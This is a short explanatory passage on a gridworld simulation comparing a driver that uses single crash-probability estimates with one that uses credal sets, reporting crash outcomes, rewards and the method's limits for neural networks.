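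If nobody has crashed on a square, its estimated crash probability is 0 for any k. Crash-free records are common even on hazardous squares, where eight observations include no crash 43% of the time. With a cutoff of 0.15, the credal interval runs from 0 to 0.85 after one crash-free observation, to 0.21 after eight and to 0.09 after twenty. Löhr and colleagues had two drivers minimise the average loss over the worst 10% of outcomes, one using single estimates and the other using credal sets. The driver with single estimates took the direct road while the hazardous squares were poorly observed. The driver with credal sets did not crash at any k.

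Only the set differs between these two drivers, so the simulation isolates its effect in a region with few observations. The cautious driver gets a lower average reward, 14 on the detour against 20.4 on the direct road. It would also avoid a perfectly safe road if it had only a few crash-free observations of it. The simulation is an easy case for credal sets because it counts observations separately for each square, and a neural network has no such counts.
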